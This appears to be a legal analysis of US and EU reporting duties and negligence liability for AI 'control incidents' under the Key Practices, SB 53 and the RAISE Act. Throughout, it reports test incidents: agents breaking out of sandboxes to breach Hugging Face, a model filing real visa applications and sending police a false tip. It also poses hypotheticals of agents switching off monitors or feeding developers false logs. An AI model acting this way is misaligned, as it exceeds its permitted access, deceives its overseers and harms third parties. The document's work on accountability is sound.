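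According to Hoefer, the task force responded that developers must report such incidents immediately and act fast to repair any damage. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quoted the task force's leaders as also warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

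On 15 October the task force held its first formal meeting and put Michael in charge of designing a process for developers to report incidents. NIST, the NSA and CISA published the Key Practices the next day. Despite the close timing, the practices and the demand differ in scope. Hoefer notes that the task force is interested in breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), while the agencies concentrated on agents that cross a boundary without anyone directing them to. A developer could follow practice 9, "Notify Government", for every control incident and still leave out events the task force wants to hear about.

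"Must" normally implies a legal duty, but it is hard to find one here. About seven weeks after the demand, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. The task force cannot create such a duty itself. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the steel seizure case, the Supreme Court held that a president's power to issue an order must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. A body the president sets up to coordinate agencies has no more power over private companies than the president does.

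Some existing statutes could support a narrower demand. The FTC, which Ferguson chairs, can order named companies to file special reports about their business. The Defense Production Act lets the president collect information about industries that matter to national defence. President Biden cited it in a 2023 order that told the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The task force does not appear to have cited any comparable authority in October.

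A binding rule would also have to define "immediately". In another test that Anthropic disclosed, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and that the police heard about it in early October. The notice came more than two months after the event but perhaps a week or two after detection. The proposed contracting rule avoids this problem by starting its 72 hours at discovery.

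The industry's own promises add little legal force. At the end of September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a non-binding White House accord in which they committed to controls and audits. Trump has called it "morally binding". The FTC could still bring a deception case against a company that publicly misrepresented what it was doing under the accord, but the case would rest on the false statement and not on a duty to keep the promise.

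In October the task force had threatened unspecified consequences for companies that failed to report, but by mid-November it had changed its approach. *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a report on the Chinese finance site 金融界, relies on an anonymous official's account of a closed White House meeting on 12 November. Task force officials advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for cyber incidents for at least the next 12 months, so that AI companies would be more willing to report serious ones. They argued that the old standards for taking action might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information.

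The change is consistent with the view that the October demand had no firm legal basis, since officials who can compel reports have less need to offer leniency in return. But it does not prove that view, because Congress can both require reports and give them legal protections, as it did in CIRCIA.

Michael's process was also unfinished. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website, says that Michael used the November meeting to discuss continuing work with AI companies on standard reporting protocols. It also calls the new policy a 12-month "safe harbor", which overstates it. The officials made a recommendation that each agency would still have to act on, and they could not make promises on behalf of state attorneys general or private claimants.

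At its first meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted its charter and started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers that will cover "model control and accountability". According to a White House account that Stan cites, nobody at the meeting discussed new laws or rules.

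### Is it licensing in practice?

Whether companies can safely refuse a voluntary federal request depends partly on how the administration has treated its other requests. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, Trump asked AI companies to let the government examine their models before release. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the order's voluntary review period was 30 days, down from 90 in the previous version. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement.

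Considerable evidence supports taking the disclaimer at face value. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* calls the measure light-touch in its title. Politico saw the shorter review as another victory for the industry. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the administration announced the accord and a further executive order in September, the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. On this reading, a developer is as free to decline the Key Practices as it is to decline a request for early access.

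The opposing reading relies on the government's actions after the June order. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban on foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5 "chaotic" and suggested it might preview how the administration would regulate AI. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis on the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that the result is in effect a licensing system.

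The June order does not make it unlawful to release a product without permission, as a licensing system in the strict sense would. But a company that has seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market is unlikely to regard the next request as optional. Companies also have fewer safeguards than under an openly declared licensing system. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts the June order with drug approvals and environmental permits, where agencies publish criteria, take comments and keep records that courts can eventually review. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on public comment and judicial review, so a company has limited means of contesting those decisions.

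Export controls carry penalties, but they govern who receives a technology, so the Commerce Department could not use them to fine a developer for keeping poor logs or failing to drill its staff. The licensing reading is therefore persuasive for the release of frontier models but much weaker for the Key Practices, which nobody has publicly made a condition of release.

The Key Practices are still indirectly connected to the June order. According to Emergent, the NSA and NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence carry out the testing under the order, and both helped write the practices. A developer that rejects the practices may have to explain its security to the same organisations a few months later, when it wants to release a model.

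The center's independence is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the center is part of the Commerce Department. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information on the testing framework. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether testers ask about the Key Practices, or what happens if a developer has not adopted them.

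### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle the matter by passing a statute, and members have introduced several bills since the Hugging Face intrusion. The closest in subject is the Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) and Mike Lawler (Republican). Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, reports that it would give NIST a year to write standards for deploying AI agents securely. The standards would cover how organisations verify what their agents do, test their reliability and keep tamper-proof logs, and would call on companies to maintain a continuous inventory of their agents.

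Even this bill would leave the standards voluntary for most organisations. CISA would work to ensure that federal civilian agencies applied them, and the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. It in effect combines the routes by which the Cybersecurity Framework and SP 800-171 became binding. The bill would not turn the Key Practices into law either. It concerns organisations that deploy agents, whereas the Key Practices is mainly for organisations that train and test them, so NIST would have to produce a different document.

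Two other bills would give the government more direct power. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, has proposed that the FTC create independent bodies to vet companies that sell AI agents and assess their security practices. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down models the department considers too dangerous. Such an order would legally require the company to act, which nothing in the Key Practices does.

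None of the three bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Sabin said in September that other AI bills had made little progress in that Congress, although the Gottheimer and Lawler bill had support from several companies, including the security firm Palo Alto Networks. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it under the new Democratic majorities.

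## Which AI incidents must a developer report by law?

A developer has no legal duty to report most control incidents to any government. California requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents", and New York and Illinois will do the same when their laws take effect at the start of 2027. In California and New York, the term roughly covers events in which somebody is hurt, a catastrophe happens, or a model deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. It usually would not cover an agent breaking into another company's server without injuring anyone. A developer following practice 9 of the Key Practices would still notify the government, but doing so is voluntary.

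Federal law adds little for now. In October, the White House task force demanded immediate disclosure but did not identify a statute that required it. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill of 25 June that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. Because this duty depends on what a model can do, it could apply before any incident occurred. The bill does not appear to have become law.

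### The three state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its reporting duty applies to any "frontier developer", a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) uses the same two definitions, set out in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026).

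A company that only rents access to a model is not a frontier developer, so these laws do not require it to report anything its agent does. The same is probably true of a company that lightly adapts someone else's model, because the definition depends on the computing power the company itself has used. The developer must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to" its frontier models, which could include one at a customer's premises, but it may never learn of that incident unless the customer tells it.

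| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Reportable event | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident, in the same words as California | Critical safety incident, in an Act modelled on the other two |
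| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred | 72 hours |
| Ordinary recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Urgent cases | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours |
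| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation, for large developers only | Civil penalties |

In California and New York, a developer must report an incident within 24 hours if it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Each state's attorney general enforces the law. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less must still report, but neither statute sets a penalty for failing to do so.

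New York's penalties under the RAISE Act were much higher, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, until a 2026 amendment cut them, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement team on 17 November, and that large developers must register with the Department of Financial Services by 1 January. IRMI, an insurance publisher, notes that the Act does not apply to the state's accredited universities when they do academic research on AI models.

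Illinois borrowed many of its core obligations from the other two states, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains. The 72-hour limit and the two recipients appear in the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The Act takes effect in January 2027, but its safety framework and audit duties start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty to report incidents doesn't depend on either of these, so a developer should probably plan for it to begin in 2027.

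Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard because developers of advanced models will operate those models in all three states. In practice, a company with one incident-reporting procedure for the whole country will have to meet the strictest deadline, which is 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days.

The deadlines also start at different moments. California's runs from "discovering the critical safety incident", so a developer could argue that it had not discovered the incident until it knew that the event met the definition. That argument is weaker in New York because, under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours can begin once the developer learns enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. An earlier voluntary notice to CISA would be good evidence of when the developer knew those facts. Slides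 from NIST's May workshop included warnings against information-sharing schemes that inadvertently trigger reporting obligations, and against deadlines too short for thorough analysis.

No reporting deadline in California or New York runs from the date of the incident, so a developer with poor monitoring can report one months after it happened and still comply. In the Philadelphia case, Hoefer writes that the police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the false tip. Even if the tip had been a critical safety incident, SB 53 would have given Anthropic 15 days from late September, when it noticed the tip.

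SB 53 also yields to a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer if the two strictly conflict. A developer testing a model for the military under a contract that forbids disclosure might therefore have no duty to tell California about an incident in those tests.

### What makes an incident reportable

SB 53 and the RAISE Act list four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (including altering or removing them) and "loss of control" of the model, and each counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The third is harm from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". The fourth is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to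 bring out that behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

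These thresholds can produce odd results. If an agent controlling a warehouse robot abandons its task and breaks a worker's wrist, the developer probably has to report it, since the statutes set no minimum severity for bodily injury. The developer probably does not have to report the same agent destroying $900 million worth of a customer's data without injuring anyone, unless the agent also deceived the developer in the way the statutes describe.

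The table applies both definitions to a few events, assuming that each involves a frontier model and that any uninstructed action is "significant".

| Event | Control incident? | Critical safety incident in California and New York? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent in a sealed test openly switches off its monitor | Yes | No |
| An agent gives its developer false logs to hide what it is doing | Yes | Only if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk and the test was not designed to elicit it |
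| An agent enters another firm's server and exposes passwords | Yes | Usually no |
| An agent leaves its task and injures a worker with a robot | Yes | Probably yes |
| An engineer stops an agent just before it reaches the robot | No, but it may be a near-miss | No |
| Thieves copy a model's weights and use the model in an attack that injures someone | No | Probably yes |
| A criminal uses a model to make a chemical weapon that kills 60 people | No | Yes, if the model gave expert-level help that materially contributed |

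The last two rows show that the agencies' definition, though broader in other respects, excludes some incidents that the statutes cover. NIST, NSA and CISA focused on where the action came from, so they left out anything a person directed. The legislatures focused mainly on the severity of the harm, so a weapon that kills 60 people counts even if someone asked the AI for it. The two definitions overlap mostly where an uninstructed agent injures someone or dangerously deceives its developer.

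Hijacked agents are harder to classify. If an attacker plants instructions that make an agent injure someone, the agencies would not treat the injury as primarily the result of a control incident, because an adversary directed it. A state official could still call it loss of control, since both the developer and the user had lost control of the agent. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines "loss of control", so California will probably have to interpret it first. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, says that California's choices in implementing SB 53 affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

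On the known facts, most of the summer's test incidents do not look reportable. The intrusion into Hugging Face exposed credentials, but nobody has reported an injury or anything near $1 billion in damage. An incident could still be reportable if the model deceived its developer. The exception for evaluations might not apply to OpenAI's tests, because they measured hacking ability and were not necessarily designed to elicit deception of the developer. But breaking out of a test environment is not in itself deceptive. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the agent that tried to win over a project's maintainer was deceiving an outsider, which does not count under the statutes.

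The version of New York's law that the legislature passed in 2025 had a much broader reporting rule. Its safety incidents included a frontier model acting autonomously other than at a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, if either gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under that wording, developers would at least have had to consider whether to report many control incidents. The legislature then repealed the text and replaced it with the present article, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

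Some researchers think the present law uses the wrong criteria for reporting. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that a threshold based on computing power doesn't work for agents, whose risk depends more on their autonomy, their tools and where people use them. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Developers also have difficulty seeing what goes wrong with a model that anyone can download, so Matias and Zhang want reporting to extend along the whole supply chain. Hoefer cites research from GovAI, a think tank, that recommends extending reporting to near-misses. Both proposals would bring state law closer to the Key Practices.

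New York could move partly in that direction without a new statute. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), the office that runs the Act may consider additional reporting requirements to help safety and transparency, including information after an incident. It is uncertain whether that power covers events that are not critical safety incidents. California's Department of Technology must review several of SB 53's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but that review does not have to cover "critical safety incident". From the same date, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, which should give outsiders their first indication of how often developers use the system.

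### The visa applications

In tests in May and August 2026, an Anthropic model that was meant to work on a practice form sent 20 incomplete visa applications through the live State Department site. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic told the government what had happened. The incident is a useful test case for reporting laws because it was plainly unwanted but did little apparent damage.

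This was very probably a control incident under the agencies' definition. Nobody directed the model to use the live site, and doing so broke the limits of a task meant to stay in a practice environment. Hoefer reaches much the same conclusion. The main doubt is whether the filings were "significant". The agencies leave each organisation to judge that, but repeated submissions to a government system seem likely to qualify. Anthropic could not have been following practice 9 at the time because the Key Practices did not yet exist.

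Only California's statute, SB 53, was in force. Anthropic is almost certainly a large frontier developer, but SB 53 would require a report only if the model under test was a frontier model. If it was a small research model below the computing threshold, California encourages developers to report but doesn't require it. It is unclear from the public account which kind of model was tested.

Even for a frontier model, the facts do not seem to fit any of the four kinds of critical safety incident. Nobody has described an injury, a theft of weights or damage on the scale of a catastrophe. The model may have given the State Department false information, but the statute covers deception of the developer. The behaviour could fall within the statute if Anthropic's records showed that the model had concealed the filings from the company's monitors. Even then, California would need evidence that the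 behaviour demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and an incomplete visa form does not seem to show that.

On these facts, Anthropic's report to the government was probably voluntary. If the same events happened in 2027, a report would probably also be voluntary in New York, whose definition is identical, and in Illinois, if its definition closely follows the other two. The shorter deadlines in those states would not matter, because they apply only to reportable events.

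A few other duties depend on facts that are still unclear. If the model filled in the forms with real people's passport details rather than invented ones, privacy and breach notification laws could apply. SB 53 also requires Anthropic to follow its own published safety framework. If Anthropic promised in that framework to report or escalate this kind of event, failing to do so could be a violation even though the event was not a critical safety incident.

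### How SB 53 could give the Key Practices legal effect

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a set of procedures for managing catastrophic risk. Among other things, the framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". New York's version, *Section 1421* (New York State Senate, 2026), requires a description "in detail".

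It is debatable whether the Key Practices fit that description. SB 53 does not define "national standard". The agencies call their document a set of voluntary practices, and a developer could deny that it reflects an industry consensus because government bodies wrote it. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework has a stronger claim to be a national standard, and the agencies link many of their items to specific parts of it. A developer that explains how it applies the Cybersecurity Framework will therefore cover some of the same measures, such as limiting access and network traffic, without mentioning the Key Practices.

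The law requires a developer to describe its approach, so it could write that it has considered the Key Practices and adopted only some of them. But it must then do what it promises in its framework. Suppose a developer states that all agents' network traffic passes through a monitored gateway, as item 1.5 recommends, and its engineers then open an unmonitored connection for a test. California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, even if no incident occurred. Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, so the next round of updates should show which developers are willing to make such promises.

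SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk their models pose or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about their compliance with their frameworks. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The ban is not limited to official reports, so it could apply to a blog post in which a developer voluntarily describes a control incident and says its safeguards worked.

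Large developers also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Their frameworks must cover the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. If an agent evades its monitor and the developer reassesses the risk because of it, the state may learn of the event from one of these summaries, even though nobody had to report it as an incident.

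The other link is California's power to accept a federal guidance document as an equivalent reporting route. The document must match the state's reporting standards and be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

In their present form, the Key Practices probably do not qualify, mainly because they cover too few kinds of incident. Hoefer reports that the document creates channels for sharing information on control incidents and near-misses with the three agencies, but a control incident excludes events that a person directed. A developer could share information on every control incident and still leave out stolen weights that led to a death, or a weapon someone built with a model's help. The Office of Emergency Services would also have to find that the document sets deadlines comparable to 15 days and 24 hours. The purpose test is easier to meet, since SB 53 lists evading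 a developer's control as one of the routes to catastrophe.

There appears to be no public proposal to designate the Key Practices, and the office would have to adopt a regulation before it could designate them. The reporting process that Emil Michael, the under secretary of war, is designing for the White House task force could be a better candidate for designation, because the task force also wants to hear about breaches and hacks. New York has a similar power, but a developer there would have to send the state a copy of each federal report when it files it.

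### Other laws that may require a report

Several older reporting laws can also apply to a control incident, mostly because of what the agent does to computer systems or personal data. They often require the organisation whose systems the agent entered, rather than the developer, to report the incident.

CIRCIA, the critical infrastructure reporting law, is the broadest federal incident-reporting law. Once its rule is final, covered organisations will have 72 hours to report a major cyber incident to CISA and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) cites an estimate that the rule will apply to about 316,000 organisations. The 2024 draft would also require them to keep logs and other evidence for two years. CISA missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for the final rule and a later target of May 2026. By 28 September,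 it had not confirmed whether it would meet its next target of September 2026.

A large AI developer could well be a covered organisation, since the draft includes all but small businesses in 16 sectors, including information technology. But Congress placed the duty to report on the organisation that "experiences" the incident. If a developer's agent broke into a power company's network, the power company would have to report it. The developer would have no duty under CIRCIA unless its own systems had also suffered a major incident.

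A rule the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 requires a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The rule covers incidents that endanger the company's own information systems or the information in them. A developer would therefore not normally have to disclose its agent's attack on an outsider under this rule, though a listed victim might. Developers still cannot mislead investors about their controls. This matters to Anthropic, which filed for an initial public offering in October 2026, because investors can sue over material misstatements and omissions in the registration document.

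Every state has a breach notification law, which generally requires an organisation to tell residents when an unauthorised person has acquired certain personal information about them. California and New York generally give organisations 30 days to do this. An organisation that only stores data for someone else normally has to notify the owner, who then notifies the individuals. If an agent copies a hospital's patient records during a test, the hospital will probably have to send notices. It would be risky for the hospital to rely on the argument that software is not a "person" and that nobody read the files, because the records would be on a developer's servers without the hospital's permission.

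A single event can lead to many of these reports. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, cites the federal government's count of 22 agencies with cyber incident reporting requirements, only three of which accept another agency's form. He argues that governments cannot harmonise the rules until they decide which actions and decisions the reports should inform.

The European Union's AI Act, like the state AI laws, places the reporting duty on the developer. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach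 of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The $900 million data loss that probably isn't reportable under SB 53 could therefore be reportable in the EU.

A voluntary EU code of practice adds deadlines. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and the code's examples include a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems. That is effectively a control incident, and signatories would have to report it even if it injured no one. It is less clear how far the EU duty extends to a model that a developer is still testing in the United States and has never offered in Europe. The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for those systems.

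## Could a court use the practices to judge negligence?

A court could treat the Key Practices as evidence of what a careful developer would have done, but ignoring them would not automatically make a developer negligent. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, and it is the usual claim for someone harmed by a company they had no contract with. No American court appears to have ruled on the Key Practices yet, so the best guide is how courts have treated similar documents.

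To succeed in negligence, a claimant has to prove that the developer owed them a duty to take care, that it breached the duty by being less careful than a reasonable company would have been in the same position, that the breach caused harm, and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates. The Key Practices are most useful for proving breach, because a claimant can compare the listed precautions with what the developer did. They could also help show that the developer should have foreseen the danger.

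### How a voluntary document becomes evidence

A claimant can prove negligence more easily if the defendant broke a safety statute. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, violating a statute without an excuse is negligence if the legislature designed the statute to prevent the type of accident that occurred and to protect people like the claimant. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, states this rule, and many courts apply it to regulations too. The reasoning is that a body with the power to make law has already decided what care requires. NIST, the NSA and CISA had no such power over private developers' tests, so departing from the Key Practices cannot be negligence per se.

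The document could instead serve as evidence in much the same way as industry custom. Under the Restatement, a company's departure from its industry's custom in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence, and its compliance with custom is evidence of care, but neither is conclusive. The classic authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so their masters missed the weather forecasts. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still found the tugs at fault, writing that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

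A developer therefore cannot win simply by showing that its competitors also left out a precaution. But Hand also noted that a suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable. A claimant who relies on the Key Practices would need similar evidence about the disputed precaution. The agencies give no costs or success rates for the technical controls in practice 1, so the claimant would have to find that evidence elsewhere.

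Unlike custom, guidelines record what an expert body recommends, whether or not anyone does it. Courts still often admit them as evidence. In *McComish v. DeSoi* (1964), the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed a jury to consider construction safety codes that lacked the force of law. In a trial over an AI agent, an expert witness would probably introduce the Key Practices, explain why engineers respect them and compare them with the developer's controls. The developer would call its own expert, and the jury would decide whether the developer had been careful enough.

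### Cybersecurity guidance in earlier cases

People who sue over data breaches commonly allege that the company fell short of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, sometimes citing individual controls by number. Judges have seldom had to decide how much weight the framework deserves, because most of these cases settle or end early, often around the time of a motion to dismiss, when the judge assumes the alleged facts are true. No reported decision appears to hold that failing to follow a NIST framework is negligent in itself.

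Courts have become more willing to treat cyberattacks as foreseeable. In *Guin v. Brazos* (2006), a thief stole a laptop containing unencrypted customer data from the home of a student loan company's employee. The judge ruled for the company before trial, partly because the burglary was not foreseeable and federal privacy law did not require encryption. In *Ramirez v. Paradies Shops* (2023), an appeals court revived a former employee's negligence claim after a ransomware attack. The court inferred that a large company that kept tens of thousands of people's records in an unencrypted database could have foreseen an attack. It also did not expect the employee to know the details of the company's security before seeing its records.

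Two other decisions show how judges use advice from federal agencies, although neither was a negligence case. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), the hotel company Wyndham argued that it had not received fair notice of the security the law required. The appeals court pointed to a 2007 FTC guidebook, which did not make any practice compulsory but advised against many of the things Wyndham had allegedly done. The company could therefore have used the guidebook to judge its legal risk. A claimant could make the same point about a developer that had read the Key Practices.

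In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves moved more than $500,000 out of a construction company's account. The legal test was whether the bank's security was "commercially reasonable". The appeals court considered both guidance from federal banking regulators and what other banks were doing, and found that the bank had failed the test. Because the court considered both, a claimant who could show only that the agencies recommended a gateway would have a weaker case than one who could also show that other developers had installed one.

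Enforcement officials can treat a voluntary list more strictly than courts do. In a 2016 report on data breaches, Kamala Harris, then California's attorney general, said that a company lacks reasonable security if it fails to implement every applicable control on a list from the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit. Her report did not bind any court, but companies in California then knew what the state's main enforcer considered the minimum.

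### The argument against a developer

Suppose that in March 2027 an agent under test breaks into a parts supplier's network and wipes its order records. The developer had not routed the agent's traffic through a monitored gateway, as item 1.5 recommends. The supplier could argue its case in four steps:

1. The incidents of 2026 made this kind of harm foreseeable.
2. The agencies had named precautions against it.
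3. The developer left out one of those precautions.
4. The omission caused the supplier's loss.

The supplier would have plenty of evidence on foreseeability. Before the Key Practices existed, Law360 predicted that people would come to see cyber incidents caused by agents as foreseeable. In November, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* described even July's attack on Hugging Face as "entirely foreseeable", on the ground that OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI can contest this allegation, but a developer whose agent escapes in 2027 will find it harder than OpenAI does to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the incident.

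The developer could reply that nobody can predict what a particular agent will do. The agencies describe agents as "nondeterministic", meaning that the same agent can act differently in the same situation. But courts usually ask whether the defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. The developer's argument would be stronger if the harm were of a new kind. For example, a developer would not obviously foresee from a run of hacking incidents that its agent would injure someone with a warehouse robot.

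The developer has a stronger objection to the claim that the agencies named the precautions a reasonable company would take. It could argue that the document has too many qualifications to describe a standard that every careful company already meets. NIST, NSA and CISA say in their first sentence that the practices are meant to guide "emerging approaches". They attach "where possible" to some items, including the strict list of approved destinations in item 1.5, and they allow an incident's severity to affect which practices apply.

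Outside commentary supports that argument. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects claimants to have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) adds that negligence is harder to prove while norms of reasonable AI safety practice are still emerging. Calo still thinks negligence law can push companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

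These qualifications matter more for some practices than for others. The agencies tie the gateway and the limits on access to existing controls in the Cybersecurity Framework, so a claimant can argue that only applying them to agents is new. An argument about a missing severity score would be much weaker, because the agencies still list severity scores as future work. The caveat about severity also fits the response and reporting practices better than the technical controls, because a developer has to choose its controls before it can know how severe an incident will be.

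The parties may also dispute whether the developer omitted a precaution at all. Under item 1.5, only "required" network access needs to go through a gateway, so a developer that ran its test on machines with no outside connection would not need one. Other developers may have used a different measure that worked equally well. A voluntary document leaves room for substitutes, and the jury would have to compare the protection each measure gave.

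Such claims often fail on causation. The supplier would have to show that it would probably have avoided the loss if the gateway had been in place. The law firm Hogan Lovells thinks causation may be the most challenging element in AI cases, because models are opaque and change with each update, and because several people often make decisions between a system's output and the harm.

The Hugging Face intrusion shows the difficulty. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises a complaint that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, filed against OpenAI in September. According to LASST, the agents were supposed to have no internet access and could reach only an internal copy of a software tool called Artifactory, but they used a flaw in that tool to get online. OpenAI could argue that a list of approved destinations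 would not have stopped them, because the list would have included Artifactory. LASST might answer that a monitor on the gateway would have revealed the traffic long before July, since the agents allegedly reached the internet by 26 May.

The same complaint suggests a better causation argument. LASST alleges that OpenAI took the compromised tool offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, and that the agents used leaked credentials to request access to Hugging Face's private data on 10 and 11 July. If that is accurate, keeping the tests closed until OpenAI had confirmed that its containment worked would have prevented the intrusion in that form. Practice 7, which did not exist in July, now recommends waiting for that confirmation, so a developer that restarted a test too early in 2027 would have had written advice against doing so.

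A claimant does not always need a full technical explanation to show fault. Axios quotes Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, who compares an AI case to one in which a self-driving car runs a red light and a court may reasonably infer fault from the event alone. The comparison works best when an AI breaks out of a test that the developer had described as sealed. It is weaker when an agent has legitimate internet access, because the agent could do something harmful online even if the developer had been careful.

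### Weighing cost against risk

Even if omitting the gateway caused the loss, the jury has to decide whether the omission was unreasonable. The Restatement's main factors are the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of preventing it. Judge Learned Hand expressed the same idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. If a precaution only reduces the risk, P is the reduction in probability.

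In an invented example, a monitored network gateway costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $500 million loss from 1.0% to 0.4%. The expected saving is 0.6% of $500 million, or $3 million a year. That is $1 million more than the gateway costs, so leaving it out looks unreasonable.

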